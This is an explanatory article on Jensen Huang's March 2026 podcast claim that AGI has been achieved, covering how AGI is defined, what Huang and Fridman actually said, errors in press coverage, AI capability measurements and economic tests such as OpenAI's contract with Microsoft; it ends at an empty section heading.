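# Jensen Huang's claim that "we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, March 2026)

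## What happened, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 23 March 2026, the Lex Fridman Podcast released an interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Fridman asked how many years it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person. Several companies with a combined value of more than $1 trillion say they are racing to build it, so Huang's claim that it already existed made headlines within the week.

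In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) called Fridman's definition of AGI very unusual and wrote that few AI researchers would agree with it. Huang also hedged his claim about two minutes after making it, when he put the odds of 100,000 such AIs building Nvidia at zero percent.

### Huang, Fridman and Nvidia

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since, except for a gap of less than two weeks in November 2026, when he resigned and then returned (ABC News, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). The company made its name with graphics chips for video games. These chips do many simple calculations at once, and training and running modern AI requires much the same kind of work.

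Huang told Fridman how Nvidia got from games to AI, and the story bears on what it takes to build a technology company. Nvidia developed CUDA, a system that lets programmers use a graphics chip for general calculation, and put it into every GeForce card it sold to gamers, who had no use for it and would not pay extra. By Huang's account, CUDA raised the cost of the product by half and consumed the company's entire gross profit. Nvidia's market value fell from about $7 billion to about $1.5 billion, only just above the bar that Fridman set. University researchers, many of them gamers, then found CUDA on their own machines and began to use it for science, and the bet took about a decade to pay off.

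Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, about 93%, came from data centres. Huang was therefore talking about a technology whose growth pays for nearly everything his company does.

YouTube Audit's *Jensen Huang* (2026), a machine-written profile of the episode, describes Fridman as a former MIT research scientist who worked on machine learning and self-driving vehicles. It also reports that the video had about a million views by 19 April.

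### Language models, agents and AGI

A language model is a program that engineers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can, for example, write a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. It reads and writes in tokens, each about a short word or part of a longer one, so "boiler" might be a single token or might split into "boil" and "er". The model produces tokens one at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced. Providers charge by the token, and processing each one takes a little chip time and electricity.

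An AI agent is a language model with tools, files and some memory attached, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The model writes down an action, such as opening a web page or running code. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next action. If a passenger wants a refund for a late train, a plain language model can draft the complaint, whereas an agent can find the ticket in the inbox, fill in the railway's form and check a week later whether the money has arrived. The agent can also make a mistake at any of those steps and build on it, which is a large part of why long tasks are so much harder than short ones. Fridman and Huang had in mind agents that run on OpenClaw, which is open-source software.

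AGI has no agreed definition. In its loosest common use, the term means AI that matches people across the range of thinking tasks. A chess program does not qualify however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. A single system would at least be a candidate if, about as well as an ordinary adult, it could learn a new card game from a friend's explanation, do the household accounts, notice that a colleague was upset, and remember all of it the following month.

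Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans, which is a higher bar than AGI. If an AGI could do the work of a competent chemist, a superintelligence would outdo the best chemists, lawyers and generals. Most AI researchers treat the two as separate milestones, Kahn notes, but people often blur them in public discussion. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the US Marine Corps University website, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain, and treats AGI as another name for it. A reader who takes AGI in that sense will think Huang claimed far more than he did.

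### Where the term came from

Two people came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" separately. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a little-noticed paper for a nanotechnology conference. He worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would let a country build up its weapons so fast that its rivals would feel pressed to strike first. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take a human's place in almost any industrial or military operation, from organising and running a mine or a factory to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious.

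The term that caught on came from a search for a book title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked the existing term "Strong AI" because it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair given how well Deep Blue played chess, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

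Goertzel was never entirely happy with the name. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system is better at some problems than others, and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg had co-written a paper that collected more than 70 definitions of the word. The name spread anyway. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and, according to Kahn, put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan.

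### Two families of definition

Most later definitions take one of two approaches. The first is to measure thinking abilities. Legg's informal version, which Kahn quotes, requires only that a machine can handle "the kinds of cognitive things" that people ordinarily manage. To turn that into a measurement, researchers list abilities such as memory, reasoning and learning, test an AI on each, and compare its scores with people's. The disputes are about which abilities to include and which people to compare the AI with, since matching the best expert in every field is much harder than matching an average adult.

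Other definitions of AGI are based on economic results. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as systems that run largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The Information, cited by Kahn, reported that OpenAI's 2023 contract with its investor Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Fridman's billion-dollar company is also an economic test, since he set the company's value but didn't say which mental abilities an AI would need to reach it.

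Gubrud's original definition combines both approaches, since it begins with the human brain and ends with the jobs a machine could take over. The two need not go together, though he seems to have assumed they would. An AI that matched an ordinary adult at every mental task would pass most tests of thinking ability but would probably still fail Fridman's test, because hardly any ordinary adult could build a billion-dollar company. Conversely, a system with large gaps in its abilities might make a great deal of money from the few things it does well. Kahn similarly describes Fridman's measure as more specific than most definitions of AGI but also narrower, since a successful business may not require the whole range of human thinking.

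People in AI have long used a single test in place of a definition, with mixed results. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, finding intelligence hard to define, proposed asking whether a judge reading a typed conversation could tell the machine from the person. In the 1960s Eliza, a chatbot that mimicked a psychotherapist mostly by following fixed rules, persuaded some users that it understood them. In 2014 another chatbot, "Eugene Goostman", officially passed a live Turing test competition while lacking most human mental skills. Both programs did well on Turing's test, or something close to it, without the general ability he wanted it to detect.

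### What AI could do in March 2026, and in December

Huang was speaking in March 2026, and the best AI systems have improved a good deal since. The most widely quoted measure of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, puts the longest time horizon in mid-January at about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher's forecasts for the whole of 2026 looked too cautious within weeks. By late February the leader was Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in the calculation, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*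 gives the revised figure as about 12. That figure is still uncertain because most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for anyone running a business, and at 80% the horizon was roughly an hour.

In March 2026, AI agents could often finish a day's programming when the goal was clear. But Kahn wrote that month that they still invented facts, struggled to plan over long periods, and could not learn from experience as a person does.

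By December, AI models were clearly stronger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers an unusually direct comparison with the March level. Two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's later Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task, and Anthropic has released better models since. In November, METR (2026) judged that one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

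The gains are much more uneven on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR's latest tests, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended work. In one task the models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results were similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI ability. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

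How far the test results apply to real work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is evidence mainly against the extrapolations, and less against what METR measured on its own tasks. But running a company is much closer to the messy work in Naam's figures than to a programming problem whose answer a computer can check.

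## What exactly did Fridman ask, and what did Huang answer?

The exchange that made the headlines lasted less than three and a half minutes, from 1:55:06 to about 1:58:28 in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. (It starts at 2:01:18 in the audio version because about six minutes of sponsor messages come first, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#494* page.) Fridman began by agreeing with Huang's earlier point that the date of AGI depends on how you define it. He then proposed his own definition and warned that it was perhaps "ridiculous".

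### The question

Fridman first asked about an AI that could "essentially do your job", and immediately defined this as being able to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company". That bar is a good deal lower than running Nvidia, which the episode's title calls a $4 trillion company. Fridman had begun with just "run" and then corrected himself, which makes the test harder in one way, because an AI that starts a company has no existing products or customers to take over.

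Huang interrupted before Fridman could name a price. "A good one or a one?" he asked. He may have been joking, but someone who wanted to know how low the standard was before saying whether AI could meet it would ask the same thing. Fridman replied "No" and said the company had to be worth more than a billion dollars, which is one four-thousandth of Nvidia's value. That doesn't really answer Huang's question, because investors can put a high price on a bad company. The word "successful," used a moment earlier, still applied, but neither of them said what it meant.

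Fridman then said the AI would have to innovate, find customers and sell to them, manage, and build a team of "some agents, some humans". So the AI could hire people, but Fridman didn't say how much of the work those people could do, or whether a human owner could supply the idea and the money at the start.

Finally he asked whether all this was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. "Now" was not one of the options.

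### The answer

Huang said it was now, and that he thought "we've achieved AGI". To check that he had understood, Fridman asked whether an AI system like this could really run a company. Six seconds after his first answer, Huang replied, "Possible." That is a much weaker claim than saying AGI has been achieved, because something possible may never happen.

Huang immediately gave his reason: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He said it was "not out of the question" that an agent could create a web service, "some interesting little app", that a few billion people used for 50 cents before it went out of business.

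If each user pays 50 cents in total, two billion users bring in $1 billion and three billion bring in $1.5 billion, so Huang may well have worked backwards from Fridman's figure. Three billion users would be more than a third of the world's population, which is a lot for a small app. Fridman had also asked what the company would be worth, not how much it would take in. A company's worth is what buyers would pay for it, which depends mostly on what they expect it to earn in future. Buyers who knew that the app was about to fold would pay only for the company's remaining cash. Huang's company would therefore reach $1 billion only if it had kept nearly all its revenue, or if investors hadn't yet noticed that the craze was ending. The second case is plausible, since investors made that mistake with many internet companies around 2000.

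Huang himself made the comparison with the internet boom, saying that most of those companies' websites were no more sophisticated than what OpenClaw could produce today. This is the most solid part of his answer, given how well agents could already program. But building the site covers only part of Fridman's list. Huang didn't explain how the agent would find customers, let alone manage a team. Fridman supplied the missing step, suggesting that the app would go viral and the agent would turn the attention into money. Huang admitted that he didn't know what the app would be, and said he couldn't have predicted any of the internet hits either.

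Fridman said this would get a lot of people excited, since it sounded as if anyone could launch an agent and get rich. "It's happening right now," Huang replied. He described people in China getting their agents to look for jobs and try to earn money, which is a report of attempts rather than of fortunes already made. He then went back to things that wouldn't surprise him, such as a very cute digital influencer, or a social app that feeds something like a Tamagotchi (a virtual pet from the 1990s) and that a lot of people use for a couple of months before it dies away. He didn't name any company that an AI had started or any sum that an AI had earned.

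Then, without any prompting from Fridman, he said that the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia were "zero percent".

### Did Huang take it back?

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'* (Field, 2026), an article for The Verge, ran under a subheading that said Huang "seemed to slightly walk back the claim". Kahn likewise treats the remark about "forever" as a hedge. TechSpot goes further, reporting that Huang conceded that current AI may not yet match human capability. Huang did not concede this in this exchange, and he did not discuss human ability in general.

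The order of the words counts against the walk-back reading, at least for the first caveat. Huang gave "you didn't say forever" as the reason for his yes. He read Fridman's definition literally, so the AI didn't have to do anything Fridman had left out. His earlier question, "A good one or a one?", also fits, because he asked it before he had made any claim to soften. His argument that AGI is here depends on the short-lived app.

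The zero percent remark is harder to explain away, because it implies that AI fails the test in Fridman's opening words. An AI that has no chance of building Nvidia can hardly "do your job" when Fridman is addressing the man who built it over 33 years. Fridman's definition includes starting and growing the company, so an AI that could only run Nvidia day to day wouldn't meet it, and Huang didn't claim that an agent could do even that.

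There is no contradiction under the longer wording, because a company can be worth a billion dollars without being anything like Nvidia, and an agent might produce one and not the other. The problem there is the word "successful". A company that closes within months isn't successful in the ordinary sense, and "grow, and run" suggests something that keeps going. A defender of Huang could say that a hit film also makes its money in a few months and then leaves the cinemas, and nobody calls it a failure. That seems a fair point about the app but a weaker one about the company, since a film studio that shut after a single hit would be a strange example of success. Fridman didn't press him on this.

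Huang did not withdraw his claim, but he revealed that he meant only that an existing agent might, with a good deal of luck, make a short-lived hit that brings in about a billion dollars. That could well be true, but "we've achieved AGI" is a very misleading way to put it. Readers who saw only the headline came away with a much bigger claim than the one Huang defended. Those who read that he had backed down would be surprised that he declared AGI again in September, this time for OpenAI's new model Astra, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The second declaration is only weak evidence about what he meant in March, because Astra was a newer system.

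### "Claude" or "claw"?

The podcast's own transcript appears to have "Claude" in place of "claw", which sounds very similar. In it, Fridman asks about "Open-Claude", a product that doesn't exist, and Huang answers that "a Claude" might create the app and that people in China are putting "their Claudes" to work. OpenClaw is software whose agents people call "claws". It is separate from Claude, Anthropic's model, which isn't open-source.

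Both men almost certainly said "claw" where the official Lex Fridman Podcast transcript has "Claude". The same transcript has the right name earlier on, when Huang discusses OpenClaw at length and promises to help it become "a better claw". A human made the transcript and, according to the podcast, it may contain errors. StationLM's *#494* (2026), a separate and apparently machine-made transcription, has "Open Claw", "a claw was able" and "their claws" in the places where the official version has "Claude". It isn't very reliable by itself, since it also turns GeForce into "G-Force" and credits OpenClaw to Anthropic, but a listener's notes, *From Jensen Huang*, also quote the passage with "Claw" and "OpenClaw". "Claw" fits the context too, because someone who sends a piece of software out to look for work is describing a personal agent.

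Clark's *Nvidia's Huang Says Human-Level AI Has Arrived. Don't Get Too Excited*, published in Barron's a day after the interview came out, correctly reported that Huang meant an agent based on OpenClaw. Noqta's *Jensen Huang Declares 'We Have Achieved AGI,' Sparking Fierce Industry Debate* (2026) instead has him speaking of "a model like Claude". That mistake is easy to make from the official transcript, but it changes what Huang was talking about. OpenClaw can run on models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so Huang wasn't saying that Anthropic had achieved AGI.

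### Other mistakes in the reporting

A more serious error is to report that Huang said Nvidia had achieved AGI. gentic.news' *Jensen Huang Claims NVIDIA Has 'Achieved AGI' in Lex Fridman Interview* (2026), which carries an "AI-Generated" label, contains this error, as does a blog post with the same headline as Field's article, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'* (2026). The cause is presumably the word "we", which chief executives often use to mean their company. That reading doesn't make sense here, because Fridman had asked about AI in general and Huang's example was an open-source project that other people had built. Earlier in the interview, Huang had also said that OpenClaw became possible only after models such as Claude and GPT reached a certain level, and he credited their makers. "We" most likely means the AI industry, or perhaps humanity.

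Roytburg made a different mistake in September, writing in Fortune that Huang "defined the word himself" in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Fridman supplied that definition, as Kahn had correctly reported in the same magazine six months earlier. If Huang had picked the test himself, it would look as though he had chosen it because AI could meet it. He instead accepted Fridman's test and interpreted it as generously as he could, which is still open to criticism but less calculated.

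YouTube Audit accuses Huang of redefining AGI, and its evidence includes a quotation attributed to him that begins "If you define AGI as running a $1B company". That sentence does not appear in the exchange, and the timestamp YouTube Audit gives for it, 1:48:00, is seven minutes before Fridman brought up the subject.

Smaller errors are common. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes Fridman's test as a company "worth billions of dollars", but he said more than a billion, and Huang's reply depends on that exact figure. Clark opens with "We've achieved AGI" and leaves out the "I think" before it. A photo caption in Kahn's otherwise careful article reports Huang as saying that "AGI has already been achieved", words he didn't use in the exchange. Each change makes an offhand opinion sound more like an announcement.

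### Radiologists and other jobs

Right after the zero percent remark, Huang turned to people's fear of losing their work. He said he wanted to remind them that the purpose of a job and the tasks and tools it involves are "related, not the same". He had done his own job for more than three decades, he said, while the tools kept changing, sometimes drastically within two or three years.

His main example was radiology. He said AI researchers had predicted that radiologists would be the first to lose their jobs, because computers would soon read scans better than people. According to Huang, computers did become superhuman at this around 2019 or 2020, and AI now drives every radiology system, yet the number of radiologists has grown and the world is short of them. He argued that a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease, and that reading scans is only a task that serves it. When AI makes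 the reading faster, he said, hospitals can scan and treat more patients and earn more money, so they need more radiologists. *From Jensen Huang*, written by a listener, identifies this as the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used.

YouTube Audit rates the story as partly verified. It finds that both the number of radiologists and their typical pay have risen since 2019, citing US labour statistics and surveys of doctors' pay without giving the figures, and it confirms that there is a shortage of radiologists. It disputes the word "superhuman" because AI matches or beats people at certain well-defined tasks, such as reading some mammograms and sorting chest X-rays by urgency, but not across all of a radiologist's work.

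That correction weakens Huang's argument. If AI can do only some of the reading, radiologists may have kept their jobs because the machines couldn't replace them, and the distinction between purpose and task may have little to do with it. An ageing population would also need more scans with or without AI. Huang blames part of the shortage on the predictions, which he thinks scared people away from the profession. That would help explain why there are too few radiologists, but it isn't evidence that AI creates a need for more.

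Huang's reassurance is also in tension with what he had said a couple of minutes earlier. It works if AI takes over the tasks of a job and people keep its purpose. But an AGI in the usual loose sense could both read the scan and diagnose the disease, so the distinction between task and purpose would be little help to a radiologist. Huang can hold both positions only because the AGI he had just declared was much more limited, an AI that can make a popular app.

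Huang applied the same reasoning to programmers. He predicted that Nvidia will employ more software engineers because their purpose is to solve problems and he never cared how many lines of code they wrote. He also thought that AI had raised the number of people who can code from 30 million to probably a billion, defining coding as telling a computer what to build. YouTube Audit cites estimates of about 27 million to 45 million professional developers, so his starting figure is reasonable, but the total reaches a billion only if everyone who gives instructions to an AI counts as a coder.

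But when Fridman said that people who lost their jobs would suffer a lot of pain, Huang acknowledged that AI would eliminate many tasks and would very likely disrupt the work of people whose job *is* the task. He advised almost everyone, from farmers to pharmacists, to become expert in using AI.

### Intelligence as a "commodity"

About a quarter of an hour after the AGI exchange, Huang explained what he means by intelligence (from 2:13:34). Fridman had asked whether some part of human consciousness was beyond any chip, and Huang had replied that he didn't think his chips would ever feel nervous. He then said that intelligence is not a mysterious word, and that it covers perception, understanding, reasoning and the ability to plan, all working in a loop. Unlike Fridman's definition, this one is based on mental abilities, and Huang didn't connect it with his earlier claim.

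He also said that "intelligence is a commodity", meaning something plentiful that you can buy in bulk, like wheat or copper. As evidence, he pointed to the roughly 60 people who report directly to him. He described all of them as better educated than he is and "superhuman" in their own fields, yet he, a former dishwasher, directs them. He attributed his success to life experience, determination and a tolerance for pain. He groups these qualities with character, compassion and generosity under "humanity", and thinks people should value them more as AI makes intelligence plentiful.

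Huang's account of his success does help explain his answer of zero percent. If determination and a tolerance for pain built Nvidia, then 100,000 intelligent agents without those qualities might well fail. The account also gives him little reason to accept Fridman's test, since it holds that intelligence isn't the main thing needed to build a great company. But it is a flattering story for a successful man to tell, and someone who can direct 60 experts in chip design is probably more intelligent than he suggests.

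## Does building a billion-dollar company show general intelligence?

If determination and a tolerance for pain built Nvidia, as Huang says, then a company's value is an odd measure of intelligence. Fridman's test still has advantages over the exams that researchers set for AI models, and many of its faults come from details Fridman left open, such as how many agents may try and how much people may help them.

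### What the test demands and what it leaves out

A founder has to invent something people would pay for and can't yet buy, then find those people, sell to them, and hire and manage staff. "Grow, and run" implies doing this for a long time, while rivals copy the product and customers complain. An agent that gets each of six steps right 90% of the time, and can't go back to fix mistakes, completes all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real founders do get second chances, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows how an agent can do each part of a job well and still often fail to complete the whole job.

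The test leaves out anything that needs a body, such as cooking a meal or mending a boiler, and any subject unrelated to the AI's business. How much social understanding the test requires depends on the business. Selling software to a hospital or settling a quarrel between two employees takes plenty, but selling a 50-cent app to strangers takes very little.

The AI can choose its own business, and would be sensible to choose one that avoids its weaknesses. In *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, Confino (2024) interviewed investors who expected very small companies to do this. (A "unicorn" is a private start-up worth at least $1 billion.) They thought the most likely candidates would make consumer software, because a founder can build it once and then mostly recruit users, whereas business customers expect regular service and tighter security. Huang's app is also consumer software, so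 an AI that passed the test with it would have shown only part of what Fridman listed.

### The case for the test

Anyone can understand what it means to build a billion-dollar company, which isn't true of most AI test results. Success also depends on the judgment of outsiders, because customers spend their own money and have no stake in whether a laboratory's model looks clever.

Building a billion-dollar company is also a hard test to prepare for. Most AI tests have a fixed set of questions, and a model may do well because those questions, or similar ones, appeared in its training text. Starting a company has no set of correct answers to learn. An idea that worked last year probably has a dozen imitators by now, so an agent that copied it would be late.

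An agent running a company also has to decide for itself whether to fix the product, cut the price or give up and try something else, and it may not find out for months whether it chose well. Programming problems with a clear goal don't test this, and long-range planning was one of the things agents still did badly in March 2026. Running a company can also expose weaknesses that an average score hides. For example, an agent that writes superb code will still lose customers if it forgets what it promised them.

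### Valuation, revenue and profit

Fridman asked what the company would be worth, which is different from its revenue (what customers pay it over some period) and its profit (what remains after costs). A valuation is an estimate of what the whole company would sell for, and for a private company it is usually based on the sale of a small part. If an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a start-up, its valuation is $1 billion, even if nobody has offered to buy the rest at that price.

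The three figures can differ widely. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI at about $135 billion, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13 billion that year and burned through $8 billion in cash, according to Kahn. Markus Frind's dating website Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with Frind as its only employee. He sold it for $575 million in 2015, when it had about 75 staff. Instagram had 13 employees and no significant revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. Instagram therefore reached Fridman's billion-dollar threshold, which Plenty of Fish never did, even though Frind came much closer to running a company alone.

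The $1.5 billion that Huang's app would collect from 3 billion users is one-time revenue. If an app store took 30%, $1.05 billion would remain. Advertising and computing, at 20 cents per user, would take another $600 million, leaving a pre-tax profit of $450 million. A buyer who knew the craze was over would pay about that much for the company, less than half of Fridman's $1 billion. If buyers expected $450 million in profit every year, they might pay several billion.

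Huang's app would need 3 billion users, two and a half times as many as OpenAI had nearly four years after it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Huang, because his users would only have to use the app once, while OpenAI's figure leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and stopped. But all of Huang's users would have to pay, which most ChatGPT users don't.

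The result also depends on investors' moods, so the same AI could pass Fridman's test in a boom but fail it in a slump. In *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*, Nolan (2026) reports that one in five European start-ups now reach a $1 billion valuation within two years, which presumably means one in five of those that reach it at all.

### How luck gets in

Suppose people launch N AI agents, each with an independent probability p of building a billion-dollar company. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is only one in 100,000 and people launch 100,000 agents, the chance of at least one billion-dollar company is about 63%.

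Numbers like these are plausible. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 count of more than 440,000 new business applications a month in the United States. If agents launched companies at that rate, each with the same tiny chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a given month would be about 99%.

If people had launched 100,000 AI agents, a headline about one that built a billion-dollar company would be very weak evidence that the agents were good at building companies. If each agent had a 50% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. If each had only a one in 100,000 chance, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The headline is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with good agents as with nearly hopeless ones. A success would be much stronger evidence if someone had picked one agent in advance and allowed it a single attempt, because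 the good agent would be 50,000 times as likely to succeed as the nearly hopeless one.

The formula assumes the launches are independent, and they wouldn't be. Agents running on the same model will tend to have the same ideas, and 100,000 nearly identical apps would compete for the same users. The chance of a hit would therefore be lower than 63%, but a hit still wouldn't be better evidence of skill.

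Human founders get lucky too, and people still call them brilliant after one success. Investors are more careful and pay extra for a founder who has succeeded twice. They are looking for a repeatable success rate, and one company isn't enough to show that, whether a human or an AI runs it.

Huang's numbers fit this reading. His app example requires only one agent to get lucky. If 100,000 attempts at building Nvidia have less than a 1% chance of producing even one success, each agent's chance of building it must be below about one in 10 million.

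### Who did the work?

Fridman allowed the AI a team of "some agents, some humans", so an agent could hire an experienced chief executive, hand over the money and let that person run the company. Human owners do this often, and choosing the right person takes skill. But the company's success would then reflect the chief executive's abilities much more than the agent's.

People can also help the agent by choosing the idea, providing the money and stepping in whenever it goes wrong. Some help is unavoidable, since an AI can't open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who studies trust in AI, told Confino that most founders won't hand over tasks where a mistake could be disastrous, such as analysing a contract with a major client. If Dhar is right, most founders will keep the decisions that would best test the AI's judgement.

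To separate the agent's contribution from the people's, you would have to give similar people the same money without the agent and compare the results. A single famous company doesn't provide that comparison.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Most people would fail Fridman's test, and so would an AI that only matched them. Even on a generous estimate that 10,000 people alive today have founded a company worth more than $1 billion, that is about one person in 800,000. The rest still have general intelligence, since it is usually judged against human ability. Many of them never had the money or the wish to try, but nearly all who do try also fail.

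A defender of the test can accept this. Fridman asked when an AI would pass, and he never suggested that an AI that failed must be unintelligent. The bigger problem for Huang's claim is that passing wouldn't show general intelligence, since an agent might be good at making catchy apps and very little else.

The objection that an agent has only a narrow talent gets weaker with every success in a new field. An agent that built one company in crop insurance, another in video games and a third in hospital supplies would be hard to dismiss this way, because those businesses have so little in common. Someone could still point to things it couldn't do, but they would be arguing about exactly how broad an agent's abilities must be to count as general intelligence.

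### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

Fridman wasn't the first to define AGI by economic results. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a much broader standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A single talent might be enough to build one company, but most economically valuable work spans law, teaching, nursing and many other fields. The systems must also be "highly autonomous", which limits how much people can help them.

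The charter's definition is too vague to score an AI against, though. "Most" might mean most kinds of job or most of the wages employers pay, and "humans" might mean average workers or the best ones. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. If it does, AGI would need robots. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as covering most valuable "cognitive tasks", but "cognitive" isn't in the charter's definition, and adding it excludes manual work.

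The charter's definition of AGI also went into a contract, where vagueness is a bigger problem. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The 36-page agreement became public during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the agreement used almost exactly the charter's wording. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

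The 2023 agreement added a requirement of $100 billion in profits. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's report that this amount was roughly the most OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. OpenAI's systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

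The $100 billion figure protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI's technology could pay the investors in full. It wasn't based on a theory of intelligence, and it is a poor measure of intelligence. Nvidia has made more than $100 billion in profit, mostly from chips, which are not AGI. A real AGI might earn its maker very little if several companies had one and competition drove the price down.

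In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. Less depended on the decision than before, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. But a good deal of money still depended on it, because OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

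These terms still applied when Huang spoke to Fridman, since Microsoft and OpenAI had confirmed in February 2026 that nothing had changed. Huang's declaration had no effect on them because only OpenAI could start the process. On 27 April, five weeks after the interview, the companies announced another deal, under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. OpenAI apparently never made a declaration for the panel to judge.

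OpenAI had by then stopped treating AGI as a single moment. In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, the company wrote that it now expected the first AGI to be one in a long series of gradually more useful systems. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's April 2026 principles similarly refer to society dealing with "each successive level of AI capability". This is probably a more accurate picture of how AI improves, but it doesn't help decide when a payment should stop.

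### Suleyman's $100,000

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test like Fridman's, but with a smaller target, in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. An AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), it would think up a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and put the item on sale. Information Age quotes the instruction, which specifies "a retail web platform" and gives the AI "a few months".

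Those details rule out simpler ways to make the money. Hackaday objected that a simple spreadsheet script for choosing investment funds could make the same amount given enough time. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 takes about 34 years to become $1 million, so a deadline of a few months rules the script out. The requirement to sell a product rules out gambling. In a fair game, a player with no skill who keeps betting until the $100,000 has become either $1 million or nothing has a one in ten chance of reaching the million. If ten people play this way, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them reaches it.

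Suleyman repeated the idea in January 2026, asking whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million. The version quoted in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) omits the retail platform and the deadline, so the script and the gambler could again pass. Suleyman calls the result "artificial capable intelligence", which he regards as a milestone on the way to AGI. Fridman's target is a thousand times higher but tests much the same kind of ability, which Huang was willing to call AGI.

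### Altman's one-person company

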